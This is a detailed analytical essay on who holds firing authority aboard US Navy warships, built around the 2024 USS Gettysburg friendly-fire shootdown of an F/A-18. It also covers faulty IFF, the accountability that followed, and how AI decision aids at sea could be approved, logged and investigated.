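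The main reply to the critics is that people exercised judgement earlier, when they set the conditions for firing. Madison and colleagues note that some states and organisations accept control through programming, while others expect direct oversight. A captain who authorises automatic fire at tracks flying below 300 feet and faster than 500 knots has decided what the ship may shoot at, even if nobody approves the individual launch. The captain also had hours to consider that rule, rather than the seconds available to assess a target.

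This is a good argument for a narrow written rule in a situation that the captain understood, but it becomes weaker when circumstances change. For example, a captain who wrote a rule for an empty sector has not made a judgement about the jets that start returning through it two hours later.

The argument is also weaker if the condition depends on a machine-learning model. Suppose the captain lets the system engage any object that the model rates as at least 95% likely to be a missile. The captain has chosen the number but may be unable to predict which objects will exceed it. Testing can show how often the model errs on familiar contacts, but with a speed and height limit the captain can see directly which tracks can qualify.

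Relying on both arguments at once creates another danger. The officer who writes a broad rule may expect the TAO to catch exceptions, while the TAO may assume that officer has already considered them.

A captain can avoid this by asking, for each kind of engagement, what the TAO could learn in the time available that would justify refusing to fire. The carrier might identify the silent contact at 10,000 feet as one of its own jets, so approval can be a real decision. With eight seconds to veto an engagement, the TAO might at least act on a warning that a friendly aircraft is in the area. Against the 850 m/s sea-skimming missile, the TAO can learn nothing before the interceptor must launch. Requiring a button press there would only delay the launch, so the captain would do better to narrow the rule for automatic firing and check regularly that it still fits the airspace.

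## Technical experts, faulty equipment and the USS Gettysburg shootdown

A captain needs to know which equipment is working to write safe automatic rules, and a tactical action officer (TAO) needs to know this to check a contact properly. It is mostly technicians, engineers and programmers who find this out, and they have no authority to order a missile fired. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American jet while the ship's identification equipment was faulty and the sailors on watch thought it was working.

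### What technical experts may decide

Aboard ship, the combat systems coordinator tells the TAO what the technicians find. Ashore, engineers at Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA) supply the ships' combat system software, and contractors write and correct much of the code. Data specialists, who are newer to this work, prepare recorded data and train models on it. The table shows one way to divide decisions among these roles, though ships and navies may arrange it differently.

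| Decision | Who makes it | What remains for the CO or TAO |
|---|---|---|
| Declare a sensor degraded | Combat systems coordinator, from the technicians' findings | Whether and how to keep using it |
| Shut a sensor down for repair | CO or TAO, on the technicians' advice | The timing, and how to cover the gap |
| Restrict an automatic mode | CO, or TAO within the CO's orders | The whole decision, though experts can urge it |
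| Install a software patch | Engineers ashore approve the patch | When the ship can spare the system |
| Advise against relying on an output | Any expert with grounds to do so | Whether to follow the advice |
| Put a retrained model into use | Apparently not settled in public | Unclear |

The coordinator should be able to declare a sensor degraded without the captain's permission, because whether it is degraded is a question of fact. A coordinator who had to ask might delay, since the declaration makes the ship look less ready for combat. How to respond to the fault is a tactical decision. Technicians who want to shut down a radar for an hour may not know that the strike group expects a raid, and the TAO may not know that the radar will fail completely without the repair.

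It is less clear who should be able to restrict an automatic mode. An expert who learns that identification friend or foe (IFF) is failing has good reason to switch off any rule that depends on it, but doing so during a raid could leave the ship without a defence against the fastest missiles. A captain could settle this beforehand in the battle orders. These might require the crew to suspend every automatic rule that uses IFF once the coordinator declares it degraded, unless the TAO decides otherwise. The expert's report would then change the settings by default.

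Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, writes in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that the Navy used to send operators to long schools to learn to repair their systems. He says sailors now swap parts until something works, ask for advice from someone ashore thousands of miles away, and may wait weeks for a specialist to reach the ship. If so, technicians may be unable to tell the TAO when a fault will be fixed, but they can still explain how it appears on the display, which is often more useful for deciding whether to fire.

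The US Navy also uses the word "casualty" for broken equipment, and a ship sends a casualty report up the chain of command when a serious fault reduces its ability to do its job. The report helps the ship get parts and specialists, but it may not reach the sailor at the identification console, who needs to know about the fault while on watch.

### How a fault report should change the TAO's options

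Suppose the coordinator reports that the ship's IFF has stopped receiving replies. The crew can then learn almost nothing about a contact from its silence. Every aircraft now meets the condition "not answering IFF", so an automatic rule that includes this condition covers more aircraft than the people who wrote it intended, even though its wording has not changed.

The TAO can act before the equipment is repaired. The crew can suspend the rules that rely on IFF to exclude friendly aircraft, while keeping a narrow rule for tracks too fast and low to be friendly. Another ship can query doubtful contacts. The carrier can report by voice which jets are returning and on what bearing, and its controllers can tell pilots to follow a fixed route and check in by radio. The TAO should also warn the air and missile defence commander, because other ships may otherwise accept the faulty equipment's labels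 over Link 16.

Intermittent faults are in one respect more dangerous than complete failure, because they are harder to notice. The crew soon notices if no aircraft answers, but if most do, the crew has reason to trust the equipment, and the one friendly jet that stays silent looks suspicious.

Safeguards can fail in the same way. According to Station HYPO, Aegis automatically sends a query in Mode 5, the encrypted military form of IFF, before any missile launch, and will not fire at a target that gives a valid reply. This protects a friendly jet only if the reply gets through. Engineers could instead prevent the ship from firing unless its IFF has recently passed a test, but a broken IFF would then leave the ship unable to defend itself. A better compromise might be a console warning before launch that the lack of a reply is not reliable evidence that the target is hostile.

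### A cruiser that seldom sailed with its carrier

The Navy released its report on the Gettysburg on 4 December 2025, according to Fabey's *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment*. The report is 152 pages long, and Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) describes it as the most heavily redacted of four released together. Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who commanded a different strike group, oversaw the investigation.

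The Gettysburg coordinated air defence for the strike group of the carrier USS Harry S. Truman, which deployed in September 2024. The cruiser was the first ship to come out of a years-long modernisation programme, according to American Homefront Project's *Details remain murky on why a Navy cruiser launched a missile* (2025). Its crew may therefore have had little experience from other ships to draw on.

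Early in the deployment, the Navy found "significant degradation" in the system that lets the cruiser work with other units, according to a Business Insider article reposted by Ubirata Online. The problems affected identification, shared tracking and weapons coordination, among other functions.

The two ships had also practised little together. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that a shortage of refuelling ships on the American east coast cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two days. According to Military Times' *Five minutes of chaos*, a strike group official told investigators that the crews never had the chance to find that something did not work and try something else.

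The Gettysburg was responsible for coordinating the group's air defence, but the cruiser and the carrier spent nearly 60% of their time at sea apart during the deployment. Just before the shootdown, the Gettysburg operated with the group on only seven of 45 days, or about 16%.

Time spent operating with the carrier also helps a cruiser's crew find faults. A crew sailing alone can test whether the ship's radar works, but may not discover that the ship mishandles a jet's identity messages until they have the carrier's jets to track.

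### The night of the shootdown

The Gettysburg entered the Red Sea on 18 December. Three days later, the Truman launched its first strikes on Houthi targets in Yemen. The cruiser's crew had not helped plan them. According to the investigators, members of its watch team did not understand the timing, how the aircraft would return or how the Houthis might respond. The carrier's air wing had prepared an air defence briefing, but the air and missile defence commander had not fully approved it and some units never received it.

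The Houthis responded sooner than the crew expected. Commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the group. This surprised Captain Justin Hodges, the cruiser's commanding officer, enough that he called his superiors. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* quotes an official as saying that the group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two drones, with reports of more drones in the air.

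As the jets returned to the carrier, the CIC crew changed shifts. The crew had reduced the main search radar's coverage because one of the cruiser's helicopters was landing, and did not restore it until shortly before the engagements. The ship's IFF was malfunctioning, and so was the radar on the E-2D Hawkeye that was supposed to watch the airspace from above.

Observers on the Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. If that had been true, any fast object approaching the ships would probably have been hostile, and the crew would hardly have needed IFF. When two F/A-18s appeared on the screens as "unknown", the watch team took them for anti-ship cruise missiles. The gap in radar coverage may have made this mistake easier, because an aircraft that suddenly appears at short range resembles a missile coming over the horizon.

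The first jet was an F/A-18F carrying fuel for other aircraft. Its two crew members saw the cruiser launch an SM-2 missile and assumed it was aimed at a drone. When the missile turned towards them, they ejected, and a rescue crew later recovered them. The second jet had taken fuel from the first shortly before. Its pilot used the afterburners to speed away from another SM-2, which passed one or two aircraft lengths behind. The Gettysburg also tracked a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

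Accounts differ on why the second missile missed. The Washington Times (2025) says it deactivated before impact, and Fine Day Radio's *Takeaways from the Navy’s investigations into 4 mishaps during Houthi campaign* says the ship stopped it. The jet's crew described seeing the missile's motor burn out before it passed them and hit the water. If someone aboard the Gettysburg stopped it, at least one person on the ship recognised the mistake within seconds, but the other accounts do not mention anyone stopping it.

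### Reconciling the times

Press accounts give different times and dates because the investigators used Zulu time, the military name for Coordinated Universal Time, which is three hours behind local time in Yemen and Saudi Arabia. For the table, the times Military Times gives for the strikes and the Link 16 outage are assumed to be Zulu too.

| Zulu time, 21 December | Time in Yemen | Event |
|---|---|---|
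| About 17:00 | About 20:00, 21 December | The carrier launches its strikes |
| About 18:00 to just after 21:00 | About 21:00 to just after midnight | Link 16 is down |
| 23:25 | 02:25, 22 December | The Gettysburg fires its first missile, and the strike group staff receive the first sign of a mistake |
| 23:26 | 02:26, 22 December | The Gettysburg has fired its second missile |
| Almost 23:30 | Almost 02:30, 22 December | The battle watch captain has still not ordered the ship to stop |

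Fabey, in *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*, quotes US Central Command as placing the shootdown in the "early morning hours of 22 December", which fits. The War Zone puts the missile's approach shortly before 2 a.m. local time, and Eyer puts the shootdown at around 3 a.m. A ship may keep a different time from the nearest coast, but converting 23:25 to another whole-hour time zone gives neither of these times, so both are probably approximations.

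### What the watch team did not know

The War Zone quotes several watchstanders who told investigators that the Gettysburg's IFF often failed. Investigators also listed a problem with the messages in which each Link 16 user broadcasts its own position and identity. The table lists how each fault might mislead a crew and what a TAO who knew about it might have done.

| Fault | How it could mislead | What a warned TAO could do |
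|---|---|---|
| Stale IFF display | An old reply stays on the screen, or a new one does not appear | Query again and check that the reply matches the contact's current position |
| Mode 5 replies not displayed | A jet that answers correctly looks silent | Ask another ship to query it |
| IFF not matched with shared radar tracks | The reply arrives, but the track does not get a friendly label | Match the reply to the track by bearing and range |
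| Link 16 identity messages missing | A jet that is broadcasting its identity looks unknown | Ask the carrier by voice where its jets are |

Link 16 had been back for more than two hours when the shootdown occurred, so the three-hour outage probably does not explain it by itself. But the link had failed repeatedly in the preceding days and hours, and restoring it would not necessarily have fixed the problem with identity messages.

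A crew can know that a system is unreliable without the operators on watch knowing that it has failed. The Gettysburg's crew had experienced trouble with IFF, but the Washington Times reports that the operators who had just come on shift did not know it was malfunctioning. The investigators referred to an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

A better handover could have helped. The outgoing operator could state the condition of IFF, Link 16 and the radar, and both operators could then query an aircraft they knew to be friendly. But operators can easily rush a handover during an attack. A fault warning that stays on the screen beside every contact's IFF status would still alert the incoming operator if a tired sailor forgot to mention the fault.

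Information about the faults was also not passed up the chain of command, and the strike group left the IFF problems largely unaddressed. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the accumulated risk from the equipment's condition and the group's proficiency. Each problem might have looked tolerable alone, but a faulty IFF is much more dangerous when the ship has also just rejoined the group and its crew does not know when the jets are coming back.

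The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed to the shootdown, which is hard to reconcile with the IFF and radar faults it describes. The statement could mean that the missile and launcher worked as intended. The Navy's official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), mentions only poor integrated training, cohesion and backup among the crew, so a reader could easily conclude that the equipment played no part.

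### Forceful backup and the missing order

Forceful backup is the US Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior appears to be making a mistake. According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, the investigators found that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the incident but did not provide forceful backup, although the Navy had trained and certified them in it.

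To give forceful backup, a person has to notice the problem, say what should happen, and keep saying it until the decision-maker responds. On a busy circuit, "That might be friendly" is easier to miss than "Hold fire, that track is a friendly F/A-18, acknowledge." The second call also tells the captain what to do and asks for a reply, so the speaker knows to repeat it if none comes. The captain of the USS Vincennes received only one warning, which he acknowledged with a raised hand, and it did not change his decision.

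Technical experts can give forceful backup too. A technician who hears an operator cite the lack of an IFF reply as evidence could interrupt to say that the IFF is faulty. The technician can do this without knowing what the aircraft is or having authority over the engagement. But technicians must be able to hear the discussion, and crews often put them on a separate circuit to keep the tactical circuits clear.

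At 23:25, the strike group's staff lawyer on the carrier noticed friendly symbols on an object previously labelled as an anti-ship cruise missile. Someone then said over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain gave no order to stop for almost five minutes, even though the Navy has a code word, "bittersweet", for possible friendly fire.

The War Zone reports that the Gettysburg's crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. This is consistent with the finding about the battle watch captain, since pilots or other sailors could have made those calls. A captain who believes missiles are approaching may doubt an unexpected voice on the radio but obey a formal order from the admiral's staff.

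The five-minute delay probably did not cause the loss of the first jet, because the missile was launched in the same minute as the first warning. The delay mattered more for the second jet. The Gettysburg fired its missiles at 23:25 and 23:26, so the launches could have been a few seconds to almost two minutes apart, and the pilots' accounts suggest about one minute. An order to hold fire would have had to reach the cruiser within that time to prevent the second launch. After that launch, the order could still have helped to protect the third aircraft.

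The investigators concluded that the admiral commanding the strike group should have stopped the shot at the second jet. Bradley Martin, a retired surface warfare officer and RAND researcher, told Task & Purpose that superiors must override orders that could be wrong or dangerous. A minute is very little time to understand a confused report, find out who is firing and give an order, but it is enough to call "hold fire" if the staff have agreed beforehand that anyone who sees a friendly symbol on a target may do so at once.

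### The finding against the captain

The investigators concluded that Hodges's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" and was wrong given all the information available to him. They said he had "low situational awareness" and that his watch team could not help him regain it. The Washington Times reports that "multiple data points" should have indicated that the aircraft were friendly.

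The public accounts do not list those data points. Speed may have been one, since an F/A-18 slows to about 140 knots on its final approach to a carrier, far below the speed of a typical anti-ship cruise missile. This cannot be confirmed because the first jet's speed when the crew labelled it a missile is not public.

One could object that investigators with months to collect evidence are judging a captain who had to decide within moments, using information scattered among many people and screens. The report partly allows for this by acknowledging that earlier actions and decisions, some beyond his control, had constrained him. However, the finding also covers the preceding weeks, when the investigators thought he could have understood and reduced the problems with the ship's equipment and crew.

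The published findings describe a human decision based on faulty data and do not attribute the shot to artificial intelligence. Breaking Defense writes that the crew relied too much on the accuracy of information from the ship's technology, but such misplaced trust in the combat system's picture is possible without machine learning. The public accounts do not establish which Aegis mode the crew had selected or whether a written rule helped to label the jets as missiles. The investigators nevertheless held the captain responsible for deciding to fire.

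### Did a correct identification get stuck in the computer?

Eyer's essay, which appeared by late February 2025, gave a more detailed account of the software. He wrote that one of the Gettysburg's operators had identified the jet from its radar transmissions and apparently reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, but that the report then got stuck in the computer. According to Eyer, NAVSEA had known about this kind of electronic warfare problem since 2021.

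This claim remains unconfirmed. Eyer relied on unnamed sources and wrote more than nine months before the Navy released its report. The published quotations from the report do not mention such an operator. Eyer knows these ships well, but he was arguing that the Navy tends to blame a captain to avoid questions about wider failures, so he had some reason to emphasise the software.

Other parts of his account have more support. He wrote that Link 16 identity messages, Mode 5 IFF replies and electronic warfare reports sometimes became stuck in Aegis's command and decision software. The investigators separately recorded problems with Link 16 identity messages and the display of Mode 5. Their findings make his claim about electronic warfare reports more plausible, but do not show that such a report was lost that night.

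Eyer also wrote that another operator had received a valid Mode 5 reply from the jet before the helicopter landed. When the radar detected the jet again, someone identified it as a missile. If this is true, the Gettysburg's crew had the correct identification but lost it when the old track ended. The published findings do not confirm this either.

If an operator did report the jet by button, the operator should have received confirmation that the TAO had seen the report, and should have announced it by voice when no confirmation came. Voice reports can be wrong, as the false altitude reports aboard the Vincennes showed, but the speaker can hear whether anyone answers.

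### Undisclosed faults and $55 million of corrections

Eyer says NAVSEA decides which known software faults are serious enough to fix before delivery, and routinely delivers the software without telling ships about the rest. He accepts that this is usually reasonable, because most of those faults are trivial and perfect software would take too long. But he believes that NAVSEA rushed the Gettysburg's software and that some of its undisclosed faults were serious.

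Ships could receive a short list of known faults that affect identification or the decision to fire. A list of every fault would be little use to a TAO, but one sentence warning that friendly aircraft may appear silent would have given the Gettysburg's crew a reason to call the carrier.

A Navy official told The War Zone that the service had found the IFF problem "across the board", not only on cruisers. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis and started 15 training initiatives, which are led by its development centre for surface and mine warfare. Officials have not published a list of the corrections or the initiatives, so outsiders cannot tell which faults remain or whether the training covers fault reports during a shift change.

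More than 30 American surface warships had taken part in sustained combat operations, but only the Gettysburg was reported to have shot down a friendly jet. A widespread IFF problem was therefore not enough by itself to cause a shootdown. This one also happened because the crew did not know the return plan, believed the jets had landed and did not call the carrier. The other ships were not necessarily safe, however, because few of them may have faced a raid, a faulty IFF and returning jets at the same time.

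### Who approves a model retrained at sea?

Engineers correcting hand-written software can usually state what they have changed, although they still have to test whether the change affects anything else. They have more difficulty stating what has changed when they retrain a machine-learning model, because new data can alter its outputs for many kinds of contact at once.

In February 2026 Navy Secretary John Phelan announced the Data Edge Collection Kit (DECK), which will let ships collect operational data for retraining AI models. He said it "turns ships into learning systems, not static platforms", whereas older systems changed only through formal redesign. FedTech describes the retraining as happening "on the fly", but does not specify whether this will include air defence models, or who must approve a retrained model before a crew uses it.

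Faulty equipment would also make training data unreliable. If developers trained a model on the console labels from an engagement like the Gettysburg's, those labels would identify a friendly jet as an anti-ship cruise missile, and the model could learn the crew's mistake. Data specialists would first have to correct the labels using the carrier's flight records.

Even with correct labels, a model trained on data from a ship where many friendly aircraft appeared silent would learn that silence is weak evidence of a threat. On a ship with working IFF, it would then underestimate the danger of a silent contact. The training data therefore need to include the condition of the equipment at the time, which technicians are best placed to report.

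One option is to let the captain approve the model. The captain answers for the result and knows what the ship is facing, but cannot test the model adequately at sea. Suppose the Navy wants to be 95% confident that a model mistakes fewer than one friendly aircraft in 10,000 for a missile. The test would need about 30,000 independent examples, even if the model classified all of them correctly. A ship that tracks 50 friendly aircraft a day would need 600 days to collect that many.

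Engineers ashore could combine data from many ships and run the old and new models on the same recordings. They could then examine all the contacts on which the models disagree, which would take far less time than reviewing every contact. These checks would slow updates, which is a drawback when an enemy changes its drones every few weeks. The Navy's planned AI War Council could authorise some wartime changes in advance, but officials would be approving models that did not yet exist.

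It would make sense to divide the decision on a new model as for a patch. Engineers ashore would approve each version and describe how its behaviour differs from the last. The captain would decide whether to use it, and for what. Technical watchstanders could warn the TAO if the model's answers began to look wrong, and the ship would keep the previous version ready to restore. The captain might accept a new model quickly for ranking contacts but refuse to let its labels trigger automatic fire.

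Letting each ship retrain its own model could also lead two ships in the same group to label the same aircraft differently, because their models would have learned from different data. The TAOs might then spend time looking for a sensor fault that did not exist. If the whole group used one approved version, its ships would be easier to coordinate, but they could all make the same mistake about the same jet.

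## Recording who held authority, and assigning responsibility afterwards

After a mistaken shot, investigators have to establish who held authority to fire at that moment and what that person could have known. A warship's ordinary records are better evidence of who held authority than of what that person could have known. An AI decision aid makes that knowledge even harder to reconstruct, unless its designers make it save what it showed the crew.

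### Records before, during and after the watch

| Record | When it arises | Basis | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter designating the tactical action officer (TAO) | Before the watch | Standard practice, according to Navy training material | Seldom published |
| Commanding officer's battle orders | Before | Custom | Normally classified |
| Planned responses | Before | Custom | Normally classified |
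| Active doctrine statements | Before, with changes during the watch | Part of operating Aegis | Classified |
| Deck log | During | Required by Navy regulations | Often open, though some logs are classified |
| Combat information centre (CIC) and radio logs | During | Navy training material | Seldom published |
| Voice recordings | During | Custom | Seldom published |
| Combat system data | During | No detailed public rule | Normally classified |
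| Command investigation | After an incident | A commander's order | Sometimes, with redactions |

Investigators need the designation letter and battle orders to establish what an officer was allowed to do, and the CIC log to establish who was on watch. Planned responses list what the crew does immediately when a specific event occurs, such as the detection of a sea-skimming missile. If the TAO followed one, the captain had made part of the decision in advance.

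A crew can change its doctrine statements during a watch, so a copy made at the start may not match the rules in force when the ship fired. A useful record includes the time of each change and who made it. It must also state the engagement mode, because the same launch could follow from an approval or from a failure to veto.

The deck log is the record best supported by public sources. The National Archives' *Request for Disposition Authority* (2020), which sets how long the Navy keeps operational records, says regulations require every commissioned ship to keep one. But deck logs do not describe or explain a ship's operations, according to the guide *What is a Deck Log?* An entry might show that a ship fired two missiles in a certain minute without showing who approved them.

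The U.S. Navy training sheet for junior officers describes a fuller record. The CIC watch log is a complete account of routine and unusual events, and the watch officer signs it at the end of every watch. Ships also keep written logs of the main radio circuits, usually tape all of them, and log each radar's performance and faults. However, the sheet is old, and the logs section of the U.S. Navy's 2012 organisation manual has no heading for a CIC log, so any binding duty to keep one probably comes from other orders.

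Combat system data are the best evidence of what the crew could have known. Investigators used such data to show that the airliner approaching the USS Vincennes was climbing when sailors reported a descent. It is unclear how long a ship must keep these data. According to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Deck Log Access*, deck logs are the only logs that the command receives as permanent records. The National Archives schedule also makes records of combat permanent, including narrative accounts and "other files". Those files may include a decision aid's data, but the schedule does not require anyone to record those data.

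After an incident, a commander can order a command investigation, whose findings may lead to discipline. Aviation accidents also prompt a separate safety investigation, which protects witnesses' statements. In a case the U.S. Marine Corps (2018) documented, an interviewer told a witness that no command or administrative action could remove this protection. Witnesses may speak more freely as a result, but outsiders are less likely to learn what they said.

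### What an AI decision aid adds

Investigators can check a doctrine statement's conditions against the recorded tracks, but they may have to run a trained model again on the same data. For that, and to reconstruct what the officer saw, they need six things:

- The software version, because a retrained model may give a different answer for the same track.
- The inputs as the software received them, including any wrong labels that the crew later corrected.
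- The forecast as displayed, because a screen may round a number or show an old one.
- The recommendation, and when it was on the screen.
- The human response, including no response, which allows a launch under veto.
- The time of each event, taken from synchronised clocks.

Storage should not be a serious obstacle. If an aid saved 1,000 bytes about each of 200 tracks every second, a six-hour watch would produce about 4.3 gigabytes. Raw radar data would take much more space, so a ship might keep only the minutes around each engagement. It would then lose the raw data on contacts that the crew decided not to engage, which investigators need to judge whether the crew fires too readily.

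The Senate's draft defence bill would require autonomous weapons to record how they selected targets. That requirement might not cover a decision aid that only makes recommendations, and a record of how the software selected targets would not necessarily include what the officer saw.

### One minute of an invented engagement

Suppose a destroyer is escorting a carrier, and its decision aid estimates how likely each contact is to be hostile. The captain's battle orders let the TAO engage an aircraft if the aid displays at least 75% and the TAO has asked the carrier about it. Afterwards, investigators combine the ship's records:

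| Second | Source | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Combat system | Track 4127 is 22 nautical miles away at 10,000 feet, closing at 340 knots, with no reply to identification friend or foe (IFF) |
| 4 | Decision aid, version 3.2 | Calculates 80% hostile, assuming that IFF works |
| 6 | TAO's display | Shows 80% and "recommend engage" |
| 12 | Technicians' log | IFF receiver is failing intermittently |
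| 15 | TAO's console | TAO opens the list of reasons for three seconds |
| 29 | Voice recording | TAO asks the carrier whether it has a jet on that bearing |
| 40 | Decision aid | Recalculates 64% after another ship reports a partial IFF reply |
| 44 | TAO's console | TAO presses "approve" while the display still shows 80% |
| 47 | TAO's display | Changes to 64% |
| 52 | Launcher | Missile launches |
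| 60 | Voice recording | Carrier answers that the contact is its own jet |

According to the record, the TAO approved the engagement 38 seconds after the recommendation appeared. The TAO had called the carrier 15 seconds before approving but did not wait for an answer. At launch the contact was still about 17 nautical miles, or three minutes, from the ship, so the TAO had time to wait.

The TAO had also met both of the captain's conditions. The screen showed 80%, and the orders required the TAO to ask the carrier but not to get an answer. If investigators had only the aid's internal calculations, they would see 64% and wrongly conclude that the TAO had broken the 75% rule. The full record shows a slow display, for which the developers are responsible, and a badly worded order, for which the captain is responsible.

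Technicians had logged the IFF fault 32 seconds before the approval, but the aid did not account for it. The recording contains no warning to the TAO, although someone could have given one in person, away from a microphone.

The record cannot show whether the TAO understood the forecast. The TAO opened the list of reasons for three seconds but may not have read it. The TAO may have mistaken 80% for a threat-ranking score, or ignored the number and judged the contact by its course. The record also does not show whether the TAO took the carrier's silence to mean that the carrier had no jet there.

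Interviews can fill some of these gaps, but memory is unreliable after a shootdown. Several Vincennes sailors remembered the airliner at an altitude it reached only after the missile hit it. Investigators could also replay the minute with other officers, using a display that showed 64%. That would show how officers tend to respond, though not what this officer would have done.

Small timing errors could change the findings. If the voice recorder ran 10 seconds fast, the carrier actually answered at second 50, two seconds before launch, and investigators would have to ask who heard it. If the interceptor averaged 800 m/s, it was still about 24 seconds from the jet when the record ended, so the next half-minute would show whether anyone tried to stop it.

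### Reporting AI incidents

One ship's records help other crews only if somebody collects and shares them. CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* (April 2025) recommends that military units designate a responsible-AI officer, much as they already have safety officers. This officer would teach colleagues about AI, pass on new information and report incidents to a higher authority.

The officer would also document software flaws and users' mistakes. CSET wants units to routinely log how they use decision aids and how well the aids work. It also wants the military to keep a central collection of incident reports, searchable by operators and researchers. The Pentagon was still developing its own way of documenting AI harms when the brief appeared.

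CSET was writing about operational-level decisions, such as coordinating several units, and excluded tools for selecting tactical targets, so its proposals would need some changes for a CIC. For example, a ship's responsible-AI officer would work for the captain but might have to report on the captain's own decision. The officer would need a way to send reports ashore without the captain's approval.

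Sailors may also report fewer mistakes if a report could end a career. The Navy could protect these reports as it protects statements to a safety board, but commanders would then need separate evidence to discipline anyone.

It would also be better to define an incident so that it includes wrong forecasts the crew caught in time. If the TAO in the invented engagement had waited 16 more seconds, the carrier's answer would have saved the jet. A system that collected only accidents would then have missed the slow display, which could mislead the next officer.

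A repository limited to AI would also have excluded much of what went wrong aboard the USS Gettysburg. The Navy found that the cruiser's IFF problem affected other ships, but public accounts do not attribute it to machine learning. With shared reports of all faults that affect identification or firing, the crew might have learned of the problem before the shootdown.

CSET also recommends publishing at least some reports. Publication could help other militaries avoid the same failure, build public trust, and help another country recognise a malfunction that looks like an attack. But an enemy could exploit a report describing exactly which aircraft a model misidentifies. A navy could publish the kind of failure and the remedy while keeping the technical details classified.

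### What the Navy disclosed about the Gettysburg

Task & Purpose reported that US Central Command's first statement mentioned only the jet that the Gettysburg shot down. Almost a year later, the Navy's investigation disclosed the near miss and the third aircraft that the cruiser had tracked.

The Navy has said little about what happened to the people involved. Captain Justin Hodges, who had commanded the cruiser since February 2023, left on 30 January 2025, while investigations were still under way. *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident* (2025), a Military.com article, quotes officials as saying that the change of command was on schedule. Military Times wrote that he "was relieved", but navies use that word for both routine handovers and dismissals. The Washington Times noted that the redacted report does not say whether the Navy fired him for cause.

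U.S. Fleet Forces Command referred only to "appropriate accountability actions". According to The War Zone, a senior officer told reporters that these actions covered all the operators involved, but felt no obligation to "publish those results to the world". The Navy redacted the names of those responsible and any punishments. Investigators recorded that the aircrew had been upset by what they saw as a lack of accountability.

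In other cases the Navy has been more open. In the same Fleet Forces statement, it disclosed that it had relieved the captain of the carrier USS Harry S. Truman after a collision in February 2025. *Navy fires commanding officer of USS Truxtun following collision with supply ship* (Ceder, 2026) reported that the Navy publicly fired the captain of that destroyer in February 2026, 11 days after a collision that slightly injured two sailors. The investigation was still going on. The stated reason, "loss of confidence", is a standard phrase, so even a public dismissal may reveal little about what the captain did wrong.

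By contrast, IBTimes UK's *USS Michael Murphy Commander Quietly Relieved Mid-Deployment* (2026) reports that the Navy removed a destroyer captain on 27 September 2026 and did not disclose it for more than six weeks. That autumn, two senior members of Congress complained about other unannounced dismissals, aboard a submarine.

Some secrecy is justified because publicity can make later proceedings unfair. After the destroyer USS Fitzgerald's fatal collision in 2017, the Navy held a press conference hours before the disciplinary hearing of her captain, Bryce Benson, and announced that it would fire him, according to ProPublica's *Blame Over Justice*. A judge later found that the Navy's top officer had violated protections against undue command influence, which are meant to stop senior officers from swaying military trials. ProPublica called the resulting prosecutions "in shambles". This concern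 is weaker once proceedings are over, and the Navy said in December 2025 that it had already taken action over the Gettysburg.

### How far the captain's responsibility extends

Under the Navy's principle of undivided command responsibility, the captain answers for the whole ship, including what he or she delegated. (In international criminal law, "command responsibility" refers more narrowly to the liability of commanders who fail to prevent or punish their subordinates' war crimes.) Supporters can argue that the principle stops a captain from blaming the TAO, the software or a distant engineer. It also encourages captains to learn about faults before a fight.

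Critics can reply that a captain may have to answer for an outcome without deserving all the blame for it. A captain cannot correct an undisclosed software fault or add training time the fleet did not schedule. If investigators hold only the captain responsible, the people who can fix those problems may have less reason to do so.

The Gettysburg investigation partly reflects both views. It blamed Hodges most, but Breaking Defense reports that it found some culpability up and down the chain of command. The fleet commander also admitted in writing that he had failed to assess the risk. The Navy thus divided the blame but held the captain responsible for the decision to fire.

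Better records of fault reports would make that division easier to judge. The U.S. Navy organisation manual requires commanders to keep their immediate superior informed of the condition of their command. If a captain reports that IFF keeps failing, a superior who sends the ship into combat anyway shares responsibility. In the Gettysburg's case, the public accounts do not establish which superiors knew about the faults, or when.

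### A responsibility gap or a moral crumple zone?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn can create a "responsibility gap". If the makers and users of such a machine cannot predict or control its behaviour, nobody may deserve blame for the result. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. For example, a ship might fire automatically because a trained model labels a friendly jet a missile. The developers would not have intended or foreseen that label, the captain would have had no way to predict it, and punishing the software would make no sense.

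The usual reply is that the developers and the captain chose to rely on a model they knew could make unpredictable mistakes. People disagree about whether accepting that risk makes them responsible for a particular death. The captain plausibly is responsible after ignoring warnings or letting the model fire in crowded airspace. It is harder to blame a captain who followed orders to use a well-tested model and set sensible limits on it.

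In the Gettysburg shootdown, a person decided to fire and investigators identified mistakes by people at several levels, so it is not a clear example of this gap. Responsibility was hard to assign because many people contributed, through failures ranging from missed training to an unreported fault. Because of the redactions, outsiders also cannot tell how many people the Navy punished.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a different danger, which she called the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the human nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, despite having had only limited control, and this protects the system and those behind it. A TAO who had four seconds to veto an engagement could easily end up in this position.

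Some evidence from the Gettysburg fits her description. The Fleet Forces summary left out the faulty IFF. The War Zone reported that the senior officer at the press briefing, who would not publish the action taken against operators, praised contractors for correcting Aegis software quickly.

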